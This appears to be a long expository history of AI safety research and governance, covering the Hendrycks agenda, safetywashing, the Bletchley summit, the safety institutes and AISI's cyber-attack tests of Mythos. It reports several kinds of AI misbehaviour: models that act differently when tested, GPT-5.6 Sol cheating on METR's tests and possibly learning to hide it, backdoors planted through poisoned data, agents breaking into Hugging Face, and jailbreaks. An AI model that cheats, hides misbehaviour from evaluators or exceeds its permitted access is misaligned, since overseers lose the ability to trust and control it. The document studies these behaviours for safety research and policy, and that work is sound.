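Hidden functionality is harder to find. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a face recognition system so that it gives access to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The attacker could do this by posting a few doctored pictures online and waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed contests in which some researchers plant backdoors and others search for them. They also urged large research groups to scan their models for dangerous abilities that nobody had yet observed.

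"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" warned that scans for a model's abilities might miss some of them. In an earlier experiment with simulated evolution, digital organisms had evolved to "play dead" when they detected a test and to behave differently afterwards. An advanced model could learn something similar without malice, because deception earned it more human approval. In 2026, METR worried that the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol might do something like this in practice.

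### One real alarm in 106

An anomaly detector can look excellent in a test and be nearly useless in service. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that the detector catches 95% of the anomalies but also flags 1% of the normal inputs. (The numbers are invented.) A million inputs contain 100 anomalies, of which it catches 95. They also contain 999,900 normal inputs, of which it flags 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

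95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

or about one in 106. If an operator needs a minute to check each alarm, it takes 168 hours, more than four working weeks, to find the 95 anomalies.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. This one classifies 99% of inputs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. A test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs is also misleading, because 95 out of every 96 alarms on it would be real. Catching more anomalies would barely help, because even if the detector caught all of them, only one in 101 alarms in use would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one normal input in 10,500 instead of one in 100.

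Useful tests therefore measure how many anomalies a detector catches at a false alarm rate its operators can tolerate, and estimate what share of its alarms would be real if anomalies occurred at a realistic frequency. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for high recall (the share of anomalies caught) and few false alarms, because staff stop responding when there are too many. They also suggested that detectors sort alarms by how dangerous they look. A malicious user makes all this harder by choosing inputs unlike those in any test, so the 95% may not hold either.

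### Alignment and the surroundings of a system

In their discussion of alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues began with the difficulty of specifying goals. A website can easily measure clicks and viewing time, but not whether its users are better off. They suggested that models could learn to predict what people find pleasant or fair, but noted that understanding morality doesn't guarantee acting on it, since sociopaths may understand it perfectly well. Because people's values also change, the agenda included systems that could help with moral philosophy, perhaps starting with problems from student philosophy olympiads.

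"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called reward hacking "proxy gaming". Suppose a neural network scores every plan an agent might follow, and each score equals the plan's true value plus some error. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find one whose score is inflated by a large error, even if such errors are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a learned objective has to withstand optimization by the system that pursues it, which makes proxy gaming partly a problem of robustness. The panels in New Orleans had made the same connection.

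In September 2021, the fourth area was called External Safety, and its purpose was to reduce "deployment hazards". In the abstract of the last revision, from June 2022, these terms became Systemic Safety and "systemic hazards", and Hendrycks (2023) kept the new name in a short summary of the paper. The new name is better because a system is not neatly separate from its surroundings. For example, an intruder who takes over the ordinary software around a model may also be able to control the model.

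Cybersecurity was one of the two problems in this area. Hendrycks and colleagues thought developers might one day adapt language models for hacking, so attackers would need much less skill. They called the severity of this risk speculative, though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than five years later. They proposed models that find and repair faults in code. Cybersecurity was the only one of the twelve problems in the appendix to receive top marks for both neglect and expected progress.

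The other problem was how leaders make decisions. Nuclear weapons worked reliably throughout the Cold War, but misunderstandings still brought the world close to catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted forecasting systems that could help governments in a crisis, and proposed testing them on pivotal historical events using only data from before each event.

Systemic safety answers only part of Raji and Dobbe's later objections to the 2016 agenda, because Hendrycks and colleagues were writing for ML researchers and limited it to problems that ML might help solve. A forecasting system, for example, would not have made Uber's managers review the recordings of their test drivers.

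### Three agendas compared

The table compares the 2021 agenda with *Concrete Problems* and DeepMind's three-part framework. "No heading" means a subject has no section of its own, although the text may mention it.

| Subject | Concrete Problems, 2016 | DeepMind framework, 2018 | Unsolved Problems, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Distributional shift | Robustness | Robustness (rare and extreme events) |
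| Deliberate attacks | No heading | Robustness | Robustness (adversarial attacks) |
| Gamed objectives | Reward hacking | Specification | Alignment (proxy gaming) |
| Side effects | Side effects | Specification | Alignment (unintended consequences) |
| Dangerous trial and error | Safe exploration | Robustness | No heading |
| Costly human judgement | Scalable oversight | Specification and assurance | No heading |
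| Inspecting a system | No heading | Assurance | Monitoring |
| Stopping a system | No heading | Assurance | No heading |
| Backdoors and unplanned abilities | No heading | No heading | Monitoring (hidden functionality) |
| Cyber defence and decision-making | No heading | No heading | Systemic safety |

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" probably dropped safe exploration because language models learn mostly from existing text, so they can do little damage while learning. The reason for dropping scalable oversight is less clear. The paper did discuss systems that verify claims a person could not check in a reasonable time, but only as one defence against proxy gaming. It treated stopping a system only as a fail-safe that an anomaly detector might trigger. CSET's briefs of the same year had the same gap.

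Hendrycks and colleagues described their paper as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. The paper discusses the 2015 priorities document and several other agendas, but not DeepMind's 2018 framework. The overlap between the paper's monitoring category and DeepMind's assurance category is therefore weak evidence that one came from the other.

### The Center for AI Safety and the National Science Foundation

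In 2022 Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco that does research and advocacy and tries to bring more people into the field. It ran an online course called "Intro to ML Safety", gave researchers access to a computing cluster and paid philosophers to work on conceptual problems. A NeurIPS workshop on ML safety in December 2022 used the four headings from "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and awarded prizes for papers. The center later offered prizes for new safety benchmarks. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

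The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, published a call for proposals titled *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on 27 February 2023. It offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with $5 million coming from Open Philanthropy. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the call followed a year of negotiation and would not have existed without Open Philanthropy's support.

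The wording of the call is unusually good evidence of the paper's influence. Hendrycks and colleagues began by observing that ML systems were "rapidly increasing in size" and "acquiring new capabilities" in "high-stakes settings". The call opens with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and enter "high-stakes settings". It also asks for robustness to extreme events and monitoring for anomalies, the paper's first two areas. An abstract for a later award also starts with learning-enabled systems "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities". The award is listed on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems.

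NSF planned about nine awards a year. A smaller project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a larger one up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system and under what assumptions it would hold, and test the claim rigorously. NSF excluded security against attackers, which made up half of the paper's first area. It also excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy.

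NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The 11 projects received $10.9 million in total. A team at Wisconsin–Madison would develop algorithms that detect data outside the normal range, one at Princeton would build a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary, and Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems during rare events. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with Illinois, were clearly about generative AI such as ChatGPT. Most of the rest concerned robots, vehicles or reinforcement learning.

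This is a little odd for a programme that grew out of a paper about the surprises of large models. The likely reason is the demand for precise guarantees. An engineer can specify that a car must not hit anything, but nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot's answers. Further awards followed in 2024. One, listed on CPS-VO, went to Bo Han of George Mason University for testing and repairing autonomous vehicle software and runs until September 2027.

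### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

NSF had excluded by-products of better performance without saying how a reviewer should recognise them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the difference between such by-products and safety progress. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the idea was Hendrycks's. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary capability improvement as safety progress, whether deliberately or not.

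They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled every test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most from model to model. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and w is the list of weights, then

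capability score of model i = (B · w)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

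Some of their results are below. On each benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
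| Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting automatically generated attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, students' scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Two of the benchmarks that did badly, ETHICS and ImageNet-A (a set of naturally confusing photographs), were Hendrycks's own work, which makes it harder to suspect him of choosing a method that favored his own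 benchmarks.

Calibration shows how much can depend on the formula. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what happened. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, it works out as

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and says 60% is perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another that is right 95% of the time but says 85% is less well calibrated, yet scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which is much better. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between good Brier scores and accuracy. When they used the square root of the average of the first term alone, it fell to 20.1%.

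The high correlations are convincing, but the low ones are less precise than they look. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 33% for a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, but with 26 models, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to above 60%. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest then available for download, and any test that a tiny model fails will correlate with capability over so wide a range. The correlation could be much weaker among the best models of a given year, which is where companies compete.

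A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues would answer that this improvement is coming anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. That is a sound argument about priorities, but it is less fair to research on scalable oversight, which they dismissed largely because GPQA measures capability. GPQA's questions are deliberately hard so that researchers can study how people might get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such experiments need to measure how much a method helps the person, which a model's raw score does not show.

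Ren and colleagues also held that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety problems general progress will solve, but Hendrycks's own predictions were more accurate than that suggests. In the post explaining the 2021 agenda, he and a co-author expected general progress to help with moral decision-making, do very little against adversarial attacks and possibly make dishonesty worse. The results for ETHICS, GCG and sycophancy broadly match these predictions, though sycophancy is only one form of dishonesty and ImageNet-A is a clear exception on robustness.

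TruthfulQA better illustrates why a safety benchmark's correlation with capability should be measured. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues cited it for the finding that language models repeat more misconceptions as they get larger. By 2024, larger models did better on it, even before any chatbot training, and scores had become a fairly good measure of scale. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck the correlation as training methods change.

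METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 revealed a problem that no such check would catch. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so in this case greater capability had not brought better behaviour. A later model that cheated much less would get a higher safety score, but METR warned that outsiders might be unable to tell whether it had improved or had learned to hide its cheating.

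## The Bletchley Park summit, 2023

Ministers and heads of government met on 1–2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre, for the first summit that governments held on AI safety. They discussed some of the same dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues had described in their 2021 agenda for machine learning researchers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm. They promised little beyond further talks and research.

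### From ChatGPT to Downing Street

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had tried a capable language model. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and calling on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In its 2015 letter, the institute had asked only for research. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2023 letter, but Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, did not.

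All three did sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, so company heads could sign it and continue training models. The 2015 letter had attracted wide support in the same way.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the same three men in Downing Street that month. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and asked why they had signed such a worrying statement. But TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on 12 June, and so about a week before the statement came out. Either Sunak knew of the statement in advance or TIME's two unnamed sources misremembered the conversation.

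Sunak also invited the three company heads to a summit that Britain was planning for November, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release. According to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), Sunak agreed with President Biden in June to host the summit, so the company heads apparently heard of the plan before it was settled.

In June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reported that his officials were still working out what this meant. Under a literal reading, a company could comply by giving the government priority access to a model already on sale. Britain first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, because testers who have them can examine a model's inner workings. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their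 most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for them too. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. Instead, their testers would send prompts to models running on the companies' computers, and the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests.

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, with no fines for breaking them. The commitments included testing models before release with the help of outside experts and protecting model weights from theft. The companies also promised to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art (Fortune, 2025).

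LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported that the Prime Minister repeated the researchers' sentence about extinction almost word for word in a speech on 26 October. But in the same speech, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, he described the risks as serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

### The guest list and the scope

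The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set a limit of around 100 participants, but its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put attendance at about 150. The government's list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 foreign governments, seven international organisations, 40 companies and other industry bodies, and 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy are all on it. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States.

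The decision to invite China was controversial. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude it, but argued that any serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended. Chinese institutions had hardly taken part in the 2017 Asilomar conference.

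The organisers restricted the summit to frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with a few specialised systems that might be just as dangerous. Their introduction described AI safety broadly, as preventing harm of any kind to anyone, including psychological and economic harm, but it limited the agenda to two risks. These were misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist using a model to plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to align with their intentions. The agenda was broader than that of *Concrete Problems* because it included misuse, but it left out the ordinary faults of weaker systems.

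The organisers gave two reasons for the restriction. First, much more powerful models might appear soon, and even their makers could not predict what the models would be able to do. Second, existing forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, already covered other harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and Britain did not want to duplicate their work.

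### Reading the Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. People usually call them signatories, though the text describes them only as "the countries represented". Chile is listed although it was not on the summit's guest list. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the declaration until October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

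The governments' strongest statements were about risk. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that people did not fully understand what such models could do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attributed the danger to misuse and to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment had been a specialist's term in 2015, but by 2023 China, Saudi Arabia, the United States and 25 other countries had accepted it in a joint text. They also agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

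The governments' commitments to address these risks were much weaker. They resolved to work together on safe AI through existing international bodies, to cooperate more closely on frontier risks, to support an international network of scientific research, and to keep talking. Under their agenda, they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". A government that already had a policy on AI could probably keep it unchanged. The declaration uses the word "appropriate" nine times, usually to leave a government or company room to decide for itself. The only future action with a date is another meeting, which the governments looked forward to holding in 2024.

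The Declaration does not mention extinction, although the host had spoken of it a week earlier. It does not set a level of capability at which a company should stop, require anyone to test a model, or discuss military AI, openly released models or a pause. The governments "encourage" developers to be as open as suits the context about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

Some of this caution came from the range of governments invited. A joint declaration needs the consent of every government named in it, a stricter standard than even Asilomar's 90% rule, so the most reluctant government can have a sentence removed. The host also did not want stronger terms. Binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, Quartz reported, because Sunak wanted to understand the technology before legislating. The Declaration did establish that rival governments would endorse the same description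 of the danger. Officials could later quote it to show that frontier risk was a legitimate subject for diplomacy, even with China.

### The understanding on testing

On the second day a smaller group discussed testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. It does not list China, Alibaba or Tencent.

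Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" in his closing speech, City A.M. reported in *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*. The wording differs between accounts, so it is difficult to say exactly what the companies agreed to.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Sunak's speech of 12 June | "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" |
| Joint statement on testing, 2 November | tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed" |
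| Chair's summary, 2 November | "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released" |
| Sunak's closing speech, 2 November | "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" |

The joint statement is the only one of the four that lists the participating governments and companies, and it is noticeably weaker than the last two. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", but the companies did not promise to hand over any model before release. OpenAI could have argued that testing its models was a matter for the United States, since the statement leaves other governments only a general right to protect their citizens. The chair's summary goes further. It records the companies' agreement to support independent testing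 of their next models, and welcomes their commitments to let Britain's new institute test models before deployment. But the summary was the host's account, and Bracknell News described the arrangement as voluntary.

The seven companies that had gone to the White House published their safety policies on 27 October at the British government's request, and summit participants urged all other frontier developers to do the same. Mistral and xAI, which were not among the seven, also joined the testing statement. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Bengio.

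The chair's summary also lists ideas that participants raised and put off to later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that governments should in certain cases presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or begin testing models during training. Another proposal was to set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. Someone also suggested that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch, though Russell and colleagues had explained in 2015 why that is hard to guarantee.

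### Who was missing

The summit drew criticism before it began. Nine days beforehand, Byline Times (2023) complained that the public could not find out who would attend or what exactly they would discuss. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, said in a letter to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

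The other complaint was that the agenda was too narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to look beyond frontier AI, and experts told Computer Weekly that Sunak paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that AI was already causing. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar argument in a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

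Matt Clifford, one of the two organisers, had answered the complaint about invitations in advance. He wrote in a post quoted by DIGIT that the government had to make "very tough choices" because there was room for about 100 people. Before the summit, the government held four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK so that more people could contribute. The organisers responded to criticism of the agenda by saying that a narrow summit would complement the work of other forums and that they did not mean to minimise wider harms.

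The guest list partly supports the organisers. It has more academic and civil society bodies than industry ones, including some of the industry's sharpest critics, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But most of these 46 bodies are universities, academies and research institutes, and the list includes no trade union. Attending also did not guarantee influence over the outcome. Civil society representatives joined the discussions on the second day, but the testing statement lists only governments and companies as participants.

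On present harms, the Declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness and calls them all "critically important", but the governments resolved nothing specific about them. Whether that was a fault depends largely on whether the other forums addressed these harms. The Council of Europe finished its treaty on AI and human rights in 2024, which supports the organisers' case. Their case was weaker in Britain, which had no general AI law, and Sunak was in no hurry to pass one.

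The criticism that the frontier risks were speculative now looks weaker, at least for cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three years after the Declaration singled out that danger, and the incident combined a serious cyber attack with a loss of control. It does not address the unions' complaint, which was about who got to speak.

### Which promises the companies kept

The governments mostly kept their promises. They met again in 2024, the scientific report appeared, and Britain set up its institute. These promises were the easiest to keep because none required a company's consent.

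Accounts differ on which companies had promised early access to their models. TIME names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* adds Microsoft. By January 2025, the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the companies whose heads had met Sunak in May 2023 had therefore kept its promise at least once. TIME reported no early test of a model from Meta, Mistral or xAI, but there may have been some, because the institute often keeps its evaluations private.

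Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune accused the company of breaking the White House commitments. Google published a short report 22 days after the release and added details of its tests on 28 April, more than a month after the public began using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking its safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The letter relied mainly on commitments that companies had made at the next summit, in Seoul.

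Google told TIME that it was honouring its commitments and that the British institute had tested the model, but also that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. This clearly departed from what Sunak had announced at Bletchley, though perhaps not from the joint statement, which says only that tests should happen before and after deployment and doesn't specify who must supply the model. Google also defended the release as "experimental", which is hard to accept because it had offered the product to hundreds of millions of free users within days.

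Other companies had also been slow to publish safety reports. By the time of the letter, xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Sunak had said at Bletchley that binding requirements would probably be necessary one day. The Labour Party promised to introduce some before it won the 2024 election, but in February 2025 the press reported that the new government had delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration.

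The British institute was still receiving early access to models in 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos that April, it withheld the model from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. But Anthropic was free to refuse it access. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute still has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models.

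## The AI safety institutes and their network

The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at Bletchley Park are state bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Three years later, both still existed, but they had dropped "safety" from their names and had no legal power to make a company submit a model for testing.

### Britain's institute

The British institute began as a taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million in April 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. At the summit the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute later changed its name but kept the abbreviation. It recruited quickly for a public body that had to compete with AI companies for staff. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February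 2024, and by May its technical team had more than 30 people.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the institute would also get a team on criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory,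 partly because frontier models themselves have security weaknesses.

The work changed less than the name suggests. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, which already covered most of Kyle's list. Loss of control also remained a concern. The government told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. A year later AISI announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, from a fund that had reached £27 million. But the new emphasis affected appointments. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in 2025 that Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had taken charge.

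### Three names in Washington

The Biden administration placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kyle had said the UK institute's new name better described its existing work, whereas Lutnick presented his as a break with the past. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The center would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity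 and chemical weapons, look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

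"Demonstrable" seemed to leave little room for loss of control, which was still a mostly hypothetical danger in mid-2025. That changed in 2026, and the center began to address it. On 16 October, the center and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An action counts as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

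By then the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that a recent executive order had directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reported on 8 November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center no longer published reports on the safety of particular systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of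 its offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (2025) | AI Safety Institute (2023), CAISI (2025), CAISSI (2026) |
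| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand or block a model | None | None |
| Director, autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete | NIST's head, acting |
| Reports on particular models, autumn 2026 | Still publishing | Stopped |

### How an institute tests a model

AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It selects models that seem likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Its researchers then send prompts to these models, usually without seeing their weights.

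The institutes want to know what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To test its capabilities, they use versions that lack many of the public model's restrictions, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, because a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. To test the safeguards, they attack them. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The experts still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

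The institute shares its findings with the developer, which can fix problems before release. The public sees only what the institute publishes, which may be a detailed post, a line in a survey of trends or nothing. The institute cannot insist on receiving a model or having enough time to test it. If it finds something alarming, it can warn the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release.

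### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

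Those exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine them. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that people would need about 20 hours to finish. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

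Mythos finished roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete attacks. In its other seven attempts it averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus, so most of its lead came from the three attacks it completed.

A simple model helps to explain how that can happen. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that p is the chance of getting past it before the budget runs out. The chance of completing the attack is then

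p³²

A model with p = 90% would succeed about 3% of the time, and one with p = 99% would succeed more than 70% of the time. A 30% success rate corresponds to a p of about 96%. These figures are only illustrative because the real steps differ in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes a long attack into one that often does.

Three successes in ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos, which Anthropic supplied later, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer version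 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one could not complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the earlier version's result on "The Last Ones", completing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic released the stronger version to its selected partners. The institute's first published results therefore understated the capabilities of the model those partners had. Testing before release generally has this weakness, because the developer may still be improving the model while the testers work.

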